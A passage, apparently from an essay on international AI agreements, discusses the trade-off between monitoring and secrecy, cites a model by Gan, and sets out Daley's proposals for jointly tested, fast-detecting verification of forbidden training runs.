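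More monitoring may also make agreement harder. Access that reassures one country can expose the other's military work, commercial secrets or weaknesses. To protect these, the inspected country limits access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents point to that doubt and demand stricter monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse because software that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes lost secrets, and the two countries would not sign if that cost doubled.

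Daley suggests designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The countries could also test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. An AI agreement could not wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

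These tests would have to measure how quickly inspectors detect violations as well as how accurately. Daley writes that inspectors get no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after the state has finished and copied the model.
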